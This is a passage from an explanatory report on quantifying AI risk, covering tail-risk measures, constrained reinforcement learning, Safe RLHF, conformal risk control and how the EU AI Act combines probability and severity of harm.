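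The result depends heavily on which distributions are in the set. A very broad set can include distributions that would never occur, and preparing for them worsens everyday performance. A narrow set based on groups protects only the groups that someone thought to define and could identify in the data. If the bank compares only the self-employed with the employed, the worst-group loss will not reveal that the model does badly for self-employed women in particular.

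Small groups also cause problems. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that large neural networks can achieve a low loss on the worst group in training and still do badly on that group in testing, unless engineers limit how closely the model fits the training data. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) addresses a related weakness, which is that each group's data may be sparse or change over time. Its method accounts for the worst mixture of groups and also for the worst distribution within some distance of each group's data, a distance that someone must choose.

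### Chance constraints

Engineers often prefer a limit to a measure, since a limit gives a yes or no. A chance constraint requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a fixed value. When the event is a loss above some level c, the rule is

P(L > c) ≤ ε

Suppose a rule allows losses above 10 in at most 0.05% of cases. System A passes because its losses never exceed 1. System B fails because it causes a loss of 50 in 0.1% of cases, twice the permitted rate.

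| Measure or limit | System A | System B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| 95% VaR | 1 | 0 | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 1 | 5 | A |
| Loss above 10 in at most 0.05% of cases | Passes | Fails | A |

If the rule instead allowed losses above 0.5 in at most 1% of cases, A would fail and B would pass, reversing the last row.

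A chance constraint is a limit on VaR. Requiring that losses exceed 10 in at most 0.05% of cases is the same as requiring that the 99.95% VaR be at most 10. Like VaR, it ignores how far a loss exceeds the limit, so a loss of 11 counts the same as a loss of 11 million. A chance constraint on a single event is easy to state and check, because an inspector only has to recognise the event and count how often it happens, and nobody has to put a number on every outcome.

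If A and B were both consumer credit models, they would be in the same risk tier under the EU AI Act. Replacing one with the other would make the product safer by some rows of the table but not by others, and the Act's classification rules do not specify which row to use.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, and gradually changes its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to earn more. In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers also record a cost whenever the system does something undesirable, and set a budget d for the average total cost:

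maximise E(reward) subject to E(cost) ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts into one score, using a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier:

Score = E(reward) − λ × (E(cost) − d)

Suppose the budget is 25, the policy's average cost is 40 and λ is 0.5. The policy then loses 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points for exceeding the budget. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ grows as long as the policy exceeds the budget, so the penalty becomes heavier. If the cost falls below the budget, λ shrinks, though never below zero. The engineer sets the budget, and training finds a value of λ that should keep the policy's harm within it, though this is not guaranteed with neural networks.

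The multiplier responds only to the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates this with a policy that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its expected shortfall over the worst tenth of runs is 100.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured the size of this gap. They trained simulated robots to reach targets without breaking safety rules, using five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, and tested each policy in 100 runs. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also broke the budget on average, so their bad tails are not surprising. The exception was CPO, which earned very little reward. Its average cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs had an average cost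 of 139.

A constraint on the tail may not solve this. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs on navigation tasks. As they tightened the constraints, the robots' reward collapsed towards zero while the tail stayed several times over the budget. In tasks where a simulated body had to run without breaking a speed limit, several methods kept the worst tenth of runs within the budget and the robots still ran well. They suggest that control of the tail depends on whether the system can reliably find behaviour that is both safe and rewarding. Their evidence does not settle this. At least one method controlled the tail in each running task, and none did in any navigation task, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause. Most results also rest on three training runs. Still, there may be limits on expected shortfall that no available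 training method can meet without making the system useless.

### Average limits in language models

Developers have applied the same method to language models under the name Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. They then maximise the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harm score at or below zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that researchers limit the average because the ideal rule, a limit on every possible response to every prompt, is hard to train for.

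Relaxing a harm limit so that it applies to the average response, rather than to each one, allows safe responses to offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one response has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful.

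They found the effect in a small language model, Llama3.2-3B. After Safe RLHF training, its average harm score was −6.92, below the limit of zero, but only 76.74% of its responses individually met the limit. Their own method replaces each score C with max(C, 0), which counts only harm above the limit, so very safe responses cannot offset harmful ones. With this change, the average harm score fell to −12.43 and 91.46% of responses met the limit. They also had GPT-4 judge responses to a largely different set of prompts. It rated 45.91% of responses safe after Safe RLHF and 68.60% after the new method. The GPT-4 percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because both the prompts and the judge differed.

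*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty, but the penalty applies only when the average harm score of a batch of responses exceeds the limit. Safe responses can therefore still offset harmful ones in the same batch.

Another option is to train directly on the worst responses. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a very small model, Pythia-70M, each trained to improve a different share of its worst responses. They scored each version with an automated harm model, on a scale where higher is safer. Averaged over the worst 20% of responses, a version trained on the worst 10% scored 8.48 and one trained on the worst 90% scored 5.57. Over the worst 80% of responses, the scores were much closer, at 9.14 and 8.74. An evaluator who looked at a score close to the overall average would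 see two similar models, even though one had far less safe worst responses.

Focusing on the tail did not worsen the broader average in that test, but it may have done so in another, where the models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the worst 20% of responses, the version trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66 and the version trained on the worst 90% scored 0.29. On the worst 80%, they scored 0.79 and 0.89 respectively. The standard deviations between training runs were around 0.25, so the second version's lead on the worst 80% could be due to chance.

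Liu and colleagues' main contribution is a single model with an adjustable setting for the share of worst responses to guard against. It nearly matched models they trained separately for each share. A deployer could choose a stricter setting for medical advice than for fiction. The law might classify the model as general-purpose in both uses, even though its tail risk would depend on the deployer's setting.

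### Fairness constraints and high-confidence tests

A fairness constraint limits the difference between groups. For the credit model, one version would compare how often the bank refuses reliable applicants in groups 1 and 2:

| P(refusal, if reliable and in group 1) − P(refusal, if reliable and in group 2) | ≤ ε

Suppose a bank's model refuses 3% of reliable applicants in one group and 8% in another, and the permitted difference is one percentage point, so the model fails. The bank could pass by improving the model for the second group, but it could also pass by refusing 8% of reliable applicants in the first, which would help nobody. Raising the first group's rate would not help the bank meet a limit on worst-group loss. But a model can meet that limit and still have a large gap between groups, so someone who thinks unequal treatment is itself wrong will want to limit the gap.

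There are also several definitions of fairness, and they conflict. If one group repays loans more often than another, a model with any predictive power cannot equalize all three approval rates across the groups: the rate for reliable applicants, the rate for unreliable applicants, and the overall rate. Engineers have to decide which kind of equality to give up, and they cannot settle that by further testing.

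Meeting a constraint on test data may be luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test to Safe RLHF for this reason, using a framework that can handle fairness constraints as well. They set some data aside before training. Afterwards they calculate the average harm score on m responses to the held-out prompts and add a margin for chance:

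Upper bound = average + t × s / √m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t is a number from a statistical table for the required confidence. In an invented example, 400 responses have an average harm score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. For 95% confidence t is about 1.65, so the upper bound is about 0.05. The average meets a limit of zero but the upper bound does not, so the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model. The developer might then go back to an earlier model or collect more data.

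The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a δ chance, here 5%, of approving a model that breaks the constraint. This 5% limits how often the procedure wrongly approves a model, not how often an approved model gives a harmful response. The constraint applies to average harm, so an approved model can give harmful responses as long as enough safe ones offset them. The guarantee assumes that the held-out prompts resemble future ones and that the automated score measures the harm that people care about.

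### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a single threshold without changing the model. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) demonstrate it on software that finds polyps (growths in the gut) in medical images. The software gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a polyp, and the threshold determines which pixels it marks. A setting called λ (unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier) controls the threshold. A higher λ makes the software more cautious, so it marks more pixels. The loss is the fraction of the polyp that the software misses.

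The engineer chooses a maximum expected loss α, such as 10%, and collects n labelled images that the developers did not use in training. The method then picks the smallest λ for which

(n × average loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

B is the largest possible loss, which here is 1, for missing the whole polyp. The formula counts the next patient as one more case with that loss. With 1,000 images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those images must be no more than 9.91%. With only eight images, even zero loss on all of them would give 1/9, or 11%, which is above the limit, so the method would use its most cautious setting. The expected loss on the next case is at most α however poor the underlying model is, but a poor model has to mark far more healthy tissue to meet that limit.

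Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the polyp experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, just under the 10% limit, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, a little under half of the splits exceeded the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the average over many calibrations, not the single calibration a hospital performs. The guarantee also averages over patients, so the software could meet it while missing an entire polyp in one patient out of ten and nothing in the other nine.

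The guarantee requires that the loss have a maximum, B, and that it never increase when the setting becomes more cautious. The polyp example meets the second condition because marking more pixels can only reduce what the software misses. The bank's total loss does not meet it, because a stricter bank loses less to defaults but wrongly refuses more people, so the total can go up or down. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the second condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however low a limit the engineer chose.

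Researchers have recently found ways to relax the condition. If the engineer chooses among m possible settings using n cases, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the expected loss exceeds the target by something on the order of √(log m / n). For 100 settings and 10,000 cases, that expression is about 0.02, where the largest loss is 1. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee instead on stability, which roughly means that one extra case should hardly change the chosen setting. So with enough past applicants, the bank might be able to use the method for its total loss after all.

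Chen and colleagues extended the method from average loss to VaR and expected shortfall, and tested it on toxic text. They generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts with the language model LLaMA 2 7B. An automated scorer rated each response, and the system could give only responses that scored below a threshold. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold, aiming for 95% confidence that the expected shortfall of the true toxicity would stay below a target. On the remaining prompts, the expected shortfall stayed below the target for tails ranging from the worst half of cases to the worst tenth.

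The method works even if the automated scorer is inaccurate, but with a worse scorer the system has to generate more responses before it finds one that passes. In the experiment, Chen and colleagues used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters and a deliberately biased version of it as the automated scorer. The test therefore shows that the statistics work, but not that people would find the output acceptable. The guarantee for their preferred version of the method is approximate and becomes exact only as the number of prompts grows. Because a refusal counts as zero toxicity, a system could also meet any target by refusing every prompt.

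### When future cases differ from the test

Conformal methods require exchangeable data, which means that the test cases and future cases could have arrived in any order with equal probability. This condition is slightly weaker than drawing every case independently from one distribution, but a recession would still violate it. If the credit model meets applicants unlike any in the bank's records, a 95% guarantee based on last year's data may provide no assurance at all, rather than just falling to 90%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantee may not hold if the prompts change.

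One response is to keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) does this for expected shortfall and tests the method on toxic text whose worst cases become more severe over time. This suits a chatbot whose operator can have samples rated every day. It would suit the bank less well, because the bank may wait years to learn whether a loan was good, and by then it is too late to prevent the losses by adjusting the threshold.

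Testers can also miss harmful answers by sampling too few, even when the system does not change. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without trying to bypass that training. With the randomness switched off and one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen did so for 63.9%.

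A request counted toward the 74.0% if even one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure does not mean that Llama usually complies. But a popular service might receive similar requests many thousands of times, and its operator would learn little about what would happen from testing each request once. Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also developed a shortcut. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the real model is to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

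Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of users phrase the request their own way. Estimates across a whole set of requests were more useful and let the researchers predict both the average and the worst risk on untested requests.

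## Turning probability and severity of harm into a number

Engineers' risk measures require someone to supply a probability and a loss for each outcome. The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability and severity of harm, but leaves the meaning of all three terms open. In August 2026, Gasiola and colleagues found several reasonable readings of "probability", "severity" and "combination". The choice between them can change whether a system counts as risky.

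### The probability of which event?

A forecast of a 40% chance of rain could describe two different events. It could mean that rain fell on 40% of similar days in the past, in which case today may well stay dry. Or it could mean that rain will fall for about 40% of today, in which case rain at some point is almost certain.

AI systems raise the same problem. Suppose that in each decision a credit model has a 0.001 probability of refusing someone because it confused them with another person. For a single applicant, the probability of this harm is 0.1%. Over 1,000 decisions, the probability that it happens at least once is

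1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Over 10,000 decisions it is above 99.9%. A provider could truthfully describe the harm as a one-in-a-thousand event, and a regulator could just as truthfully call it nearly certain.

The 63% assumes that mistakes are independent, which they might not be. If the only cause were a faulty data feed that corrupts either all 1,000 decisions or none, the probability of at least one mistake would be just 0.1%. If the mistakes were spread so evenly that exactly one occurred in every 1,000 decisions, it would be 100%. The expected number of mistakes is one in all of these cases. An engineer who reports expected loss over a stated number of decisions therefore doesn't need to assume independence, but a regulator who asks how likely the system is to harm anyone could get an answer anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

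Small harms can also build up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly. Someone who assesses one post at a time will find little risk, even if thousands of posts together do real damage.

### Harms that nobody has observed

People who agree on the event can still disagree about how to estimate its probability, especially if it has never happened. Suppose the credit model has made 1,000 decisions and nobody has found a case of mistaken identity.

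If an AI system has made 1,000 decisions without causing harm, a frequentist, who treats probability as the rate at which something happens, may estimate the probability of harm per decision as zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a view of how plausible each probability was before the data came in, and updates it. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the average after 1,000 harmless decisions is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. A cautious assessor may prefer an upper bound of about 0.3%, the highest probability that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 decisions.

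| Decisions without harm | Observed rate | Bayesian average | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Many frequentists would use the upper bound too, so reporting zero is the crudest version of their approach. Gasiola and colleagues point out that it also gives providers a reason to collect as little data as possible, since a provider that records no harm can report no risk. An upper bound reverses this incentive, because a provider that has checked only ten decisions and found no harm would have to report 26%.

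However, the upper bound would make a firm with a safe product but little data look dangerous, and testing to collect more data is expensive, particularly for small companies. A regulator who wanted to spare such firms could use a lower bound instead and accept that it will sometimes underestimate the risk. The Bayesian estimate depends on the prior. If a provider started with a prior average of one in 10,000 and gave it the weight of 10,000 earlier cases, 1,000 harmless decisions would bring its estimate to 0.009%, about a tenth of the figure in the table. For an event such as someone using an AI system to create a bioweapon, there may be no relevant record, so the prior determines nearly all of the estimate.

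Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. That would give an inspector more information, but an official who has to put a system in one tier would still need a rule for choosing among the estimates.

### Severity without a common unit

The severity of a harm is often harder to estimate than its probability. A person whose data a company has misused may have no physical injury or financial loss, only less control over their own life and some fear of what comes next. People also judge the same harm differently. For example, a homeowner may value their house far above its market price. Even an assessor who can score each outcome still has to trace how many such outcomes the system caused, possibly among millions of people.

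Money works tolerably well as a common unit for property and business losses. The Commission concluded in its original impact assessment that effects on fundamental rights in general could not be quantified, at least not in money. Courts do sometimes put a figure on such effects. In Bindl v Commission, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU.

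Multiplying that €400 by the number of people affected would not reliably measure harm, because courts award damages to compensate a particular claimant and the amounts track severity poorly. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, report that the EU's Court of Justice requires no minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage under data protection law, and that even fear of misuse can qualify. They also cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who stresses that a court can find a violation without any proof of harm. A court may therefore award damages for a minor interference and none for a grave one.

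Another option is to rank harms without assigning them units. A court reveals part of such a ranking when it decides that protecting personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, and Gasiola and colleagues suggest that researchers could infer more of the ranking from many rulings. Several proposals use coarse grades such as low, medium, high and very high.

Malgieri and Santos offer a checklist for grading the severity of a breach. An assessor looks at whether the law treats the breach as serious, how long it lasts, how widely it reaches, whether anyone can reverse it and how many other rules it breaks. The assessor also considers how the affected person, their group and society see the breach, and what it changes in people's lives. The assessor rates each item low, medium or high but doesn't combine the ratings with a formula, because Malgieri and Santos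 want a human to judge the interference as a whole. They leave out intent, which they think matters for the fine but not for the severity.

Ranking harms by severity is enough to compare two harms that are certain to happen, but not when their probabilities differ. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of causing a high-severity harm and another has a 20% chance of causing a medium-severity one. If low, medium and high harms score 1, 2 and 3, the expected losses are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second system looks riskier. If they score 1, 2 and 8, the expected losses are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first looks riskier. Both sets of scores keep the same order, so someone has to say how much worse a high-severity harm is than a medium one. A court does not specify this when it rules that privacy outweighed profit.

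### Ways of combining the two

People who agree on the probability and severity of a harm can still disagree about what "combination" means. In the earlier example, System A has a 0.10 probability of a loss of 1, and System B has a 0.001 probability of a loss of 50, so B has the lower expected loss. A severity-first regulator considers the size of the harm first and estimates its probability only if the harm is grave enough, while a probability-first regulator considers likelihood first and sets aside rare harms.

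| Approach | Invented rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Regulate if above 0.07 | Regulated (0.10) | Not regulated (0.05) |
| Severity-first | Examine further if the loss is at least 10 | Set aside | Examined |
| Probability-first | Examine further if the probability is at least 1% | Examined | Set aside |

Gasiola and colleagues emphasise that the order of the steps matters. It does when passing the first step leads to a fuller assessment, as it does here. If a regulator required only a minimum severity and a minimum probability, checking them in either order would give the same result. The important choice is which factor alone is enough to dismiss a system.

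They also describe a balancing analysis, in which the regulator considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what it would cost providers, users and authorities. The regulator then chooses the lightest tier that leaves an acceptable balance. Unlike expected loss alone, this analysis can explain the medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition at work. However, to calculate the balance, the regulator would need to express benefits and compliance costs, as well as harms, in a common unit.

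Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines this balancing with a severity-first approach. They say that a practice with an extremely grave but very unlikely effect on rights could have ended up in a low tier if legislators had used expected loss alone. Instead, Article 5 prohibits live biometric identification by police, with some exceptions, because of how severely it affects privacy and other rights. They read Article 5's references to likelihood, as in its ban on manipulation, as a second step after a judgement about severity. They also think Annex III lists only uses with severe effects, and that a provider can then use the filter to exclude a system that is unlikely to cause those effects.

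The biometric example is a weak test because a regulator using expected loss could have reached the same ban. Whenever the police switch such a system on, it scans everyone who passes, so the interference with their privacy is close to certain. A better test would be a practice that the Act prohibits even though it rarely does harm, but clear examples are hard to find in Article 5.

The filter is also a doubtful example because the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 base it on the type of task, not on how rarely the system does harm. Gasiola and colleagues cite the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices instead. If the final guidelines keep this approach, nobody will estimate probability when classifying an individual Annex III system. "Severity-first" still describes the Act better than "expected loss", but "severity and purpose" may describe this part more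 accurately.

### Rights as limits

Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to look for a number at all. Suppose a bank's redesigned credit model saves €300,000 a year in defaults but leads the bank to refuse credit to 50 people because of their ethnic origin. If the engineers assign a loss of €5,000 to each refusal, the new harm comes to €250,000, so the total loss falls and the redesign counts as an improvement.

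Someone could object to this calculation even if the figure were much higher than €5,000, because the right not to suffer discrimination is supposed to stop the bank from discriminating to save money, whatever the amounts involved. Once a right has a value in euros or points, a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh it, and then it no longer protects the people who most need it. Making violations rarer does not answer the objection, because even if the bank refused only one person on these grounds, that person would have the same complaint.

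Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, are among the main proponents of this view. As Malgieri and Santos recount their argument, fundamental rights rest on human dignity and mark moral boundaries; they are not measurable like tangible objects or natural phenomena. Raphaël Gellert, Niels van Dijk and Kjetil Rommetveit warned that merging risk with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. Gellert concluded that a "risk to a right" in data protection law should mean the risk of breaking that law's principles.

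Malgieri and Santos also worry that, in practice, people who try to measure harm tend to focus on harms that already have numbers, which are mostly financial and medical. They then give little weight to a violation of privacy or free expression that leaves nobody poorer or ill, and they can overlook the rights of whole communities even more easily.

Yet they do not rule out measurement. They distinguish a violation, which a court either finds or does not, from an interference, which comes in degrees. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them through their living-room window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is close to the worst interference possible. Courts already make such comparisons. In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that judges must assess limits on privacy by "measuring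 the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public interest is important enough to justify it. In Tele2 Sverige, it held that only the fight against serious crime could justify a law requiring the retention of traffic and location data.

This is a good reply to the claim that interferences with rights cannot be compared, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the 50 refused applicants. Calculating expected loss means adding up interferences across people and discounting them by probability. None of the passages that Malgieri and Santos quote from these judgments does either, and a ranking of interferences does not by itself permit either step.

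Treating rights as limits also has a problem, because anyone who makes decisions about thousands of people, with or without software, will probably violate someone's rights eventually. A limit that allowed no chance of a violation would rule out consumer lending. As Malgieri and Santos read them, Yeung and Bygrave respond by treating the risk as uncertainty about whether a practice is a violation, and by calling for precaution where that is unclear. Malgieri and Santos object that this gives assessors no concrete way to judge how close a practice is to a clear violation. Yeung and Bygrave's approach also deals with uncertainty about what the law forbids, so an engineer who knows that a certain error is unlawful would still need to ask how often the model may make it.

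The severity-first approach is a partial compromise. Gasiola and colleagues hold that when a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. That rule works as a limit, and degrees and probabilities can count for lesser interferences. But they would let a very low probability move a system from the prohibited tier to the high-risk one, even when the possible harm is grave. Someone who sees rights as strict limits would probably reject that.

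### Scoring a scenario

Researchers have nevertheless tried to turn harm to rights into a score. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) examined drafts of the Act and objected that they tie risk to broad fields of use. They propose assessing realistic scenarios instead, so that the same system could be prohibited in one setting and minimal-risk in another. Their method adapts a framework the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risk. They illustrate it with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

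1. The assessor lists what drives the risk, under four headings. Hazards are sources of harm, such as outdated training data or a model that nobody can inspect. Exposure covers the defendants and the values at stake, including equality and the right to a defence. Vulnerability covers whatever makes people easier to harm, such as poverty, or judges who do not understand the software. Responses are existing safeguards, such as a rule against using postcodes that reveal ethnic background.
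2. The assessor works out how these drivers interact. Some simply add up. Others make each other worse, as when biased data goes into an opaque model and nobody can spot the bias. Others set off a chain of further problems. Outside risks count too, such as unclear rules about who is liable for a wrong prediction.
3. The assessor estimates the likelihood of harm from the hazards and responses, and its severity from the hazards, exposure and vulnerability.
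4. A grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood converts the two estimates into one of the Act's tiers.
5. The assessor checks whether the restrictions of that tier are proportionate.

The last step uses a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how much the tier's restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, such as public safety, and Wx is that value's general importance. C is how important it is in this scenario to protect a competing value, such as the principle of criminal culpability, and Wy is that competing value's general importance. Each gets a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. The score for I is 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk (the transparency tier), 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban.

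Novelli and colleagues accept a tier if W is between 1 and 4. Below 1 the restrictions are too weak, and above 4 they are too strict. They allow values above 1 because they follow a principle from British safety law that a precaution's burden may exceed its benefit, as long as it is not grossly disproportionate.

In their example, I is 16 and the other three scores are all 4, so W = 64/16 = 4 and the tier passes. The text first calls this tier "unacceptable" and then "high-risk", but 16 stands for a ban on their own scale. If I is 4, the score for high risk, then W = 16/16 = 1, which also passes. Both banning the software and allowing it under conditions therefore pass. If the assessor lowers C from 4 to 2, W becomes 8 for the ban and 2 for the high-risk tier, so only the high-risk tier passes. A one-step change to one score by one person would then determine whether the product is legal.

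Surprisingly, the grid also puts a harm of "major" severity in the limited-risk tier if its likelihood is below 20%. A regulator who puts severity first would hardly accept that a one-in-six chance of the gravest kind of harm calls for little more than transparency. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might fill in the grid differently.

They also acknowledge how much the scores depend on judgement. They write that nobody can fix compulsory values for rights in advance, and that attempts to rank the EU's fundamental values strictly have failed. They suggest that the Commission could set the main drivers and general weights, while national authorities assess particular scenarios and the Court of Justice has the final say. The assessor would still have no rule for calculating how much a ban on postcodes lowers the likelihood of harm. The method is most useful as a record of reasoning,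 because two people who disagree about a system can find the score on which they differ.

In a later paper, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers keep the scenarios but treat the balancing as a qualitative judgement instead of using numbers. They describe three ways a university could use AI to allocate scholarships. Asking for students' consent and storing little data promotes privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. Selecting by income, openly but without consent, promotes social assistance at the expense of privacy. Selecting by academic record instead promotes merit, also at the expense of privacy. All three systems have the same purpose, so classifying them by purpose would not distinguish them.

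The university can use this approach to see which rights each design helps or harms, but not to decide whether social assistance matters more than merit. Ferrigno and colleagues think it is generally difficult to rank rights in the abstract. They also treat every conclusion as provisional, so new evidence of bias could overturn an earlier decision to use a system.

The FRIAct tool, described in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, still uses numbers but gives each right in the EU's Charter its own score for severity and probability, so an improvement in one right cannot hide damage to another. The organisation using the tool still has to decide what to do when one design scores better on privacy and another on equality.

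### Where providers can still choose the method

Each of these choices gives a provider an opportunity for risk hacking. Suppose again that a credit model has made 1,000 decisions without a known case of mistaken identity, and that the bank expects to use it 10,000 times next year. One provider could truthfully report the observed rate per decision, which is zero. From the same evidence, another could multiply the 95% upper bound of 0.3% by 10,000 and truthfully report that the model may wrongly refuse up to about 30 people.

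A provider could not move an Annex III system to a lower tier by underestimating its risk, because the draft guidelines do not use risk estimates to classify these systems. Novelli and colleagues had hoped that companies could use their scores to contest a high-risk label, which an earlier draft of the Act seemed to allow. The draft guidelines rule this out even for providers whose estimates are honest.

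A provider can still try to understate what its system does. The European Commission accepts that the degree of human involvement can help show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory, or only improves finished work. But a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier just by adding a human reviewer. It must also keep a written assessment, and the Commission encourages organisations buying such a system to check its entry in the EU database.

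The ban on manipulation is more open to interpretation because it depends on how likely significant harm is. A provider could measure that likelihood as the chance of harm to one user in one conversation, or as the chance that at least one of a million users is harmed in a year. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems do not address this choice.

The largest gap is in risk management, where Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to estimate its risks, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover only classification, and it has promised separate ones on these requirements. A provider that cannot use a low estimate to leave the high-risk tier can therefore still use one to argue for fewer safeguards. The Commission could remove much of this freedom by specifying the event, the period and the type of estimate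 that providers must use. Without such a rule, one provider in the example could file a risk assessment that puts the harm at zero people a year, while the other puts the same harm at 30.

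## What the EU Act asks for once a system is high-risk

The main requirements for high-risk systems are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. From 2 December 2027, the provider of a new consumer credit model will have to manage the model's risks, govern its data, document it, build in logging, write instructions for the bank and make human oversight possible. The model must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The articles set no maximum error rate or loss, but some require the provider to choose and report its own figures.

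Article 9, on risk management, connects the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, take measures against them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Article 9 does not specify what form an estimate must take, so a provider could record a probability of 0.1% or just "low".

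### Data, records and human oversight

Article 10 requires developers to train and test a system on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. An engineer might compare the share of self-employed people in the training data with their share among the bank's applicants, but Article 10 sets no limit on the difference.

Article 11 requires technical documentation but no new measurements. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, including events that help identify when it may present a risk. An engineer could later calculate a failure rate from these logs if the bank finds out which decisions were wrong.

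Article 13 covers the instructions for use. These must include some information unrelated to risk, such as the provider's contact details, as well as the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. The group results are the nearest equivalent to worst-group loss in the seven articles, but the provider only has to report them, however bad they are.

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and override or stop them. The article's one numerical requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It does not limit how often both people may be wrong.

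### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9(8), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider chooses both the metrics (the quantities to measure) and the thresholds (the values they have to meet).

Suppose the developers test the credit model on the records of 2,000 past borrowers who repaid in full. The model would have refused 70 of them, or 3.5%. Among the 200 who were self-employed, it would have refused 16, or 8%. To allow for chance, the developers can also calculate a 95% upper bound on the overall rate:

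3.5% + 1.65 × √(0.035 × 0.965 / 2,000) ≈ 4.2%

Whether the model passes depends on what the provider wrote down before the test.

| Threshold set in advance | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at most 4% of reliable applicants | 3.5% | Pass |
| 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 4% | Upper bound of 4.2% | Fail |
| Refuse at most 4% in every group | 8% of the self-employed | Fail |
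| Refuse at most 10% in every group | 8% of the self-employed | Pass |

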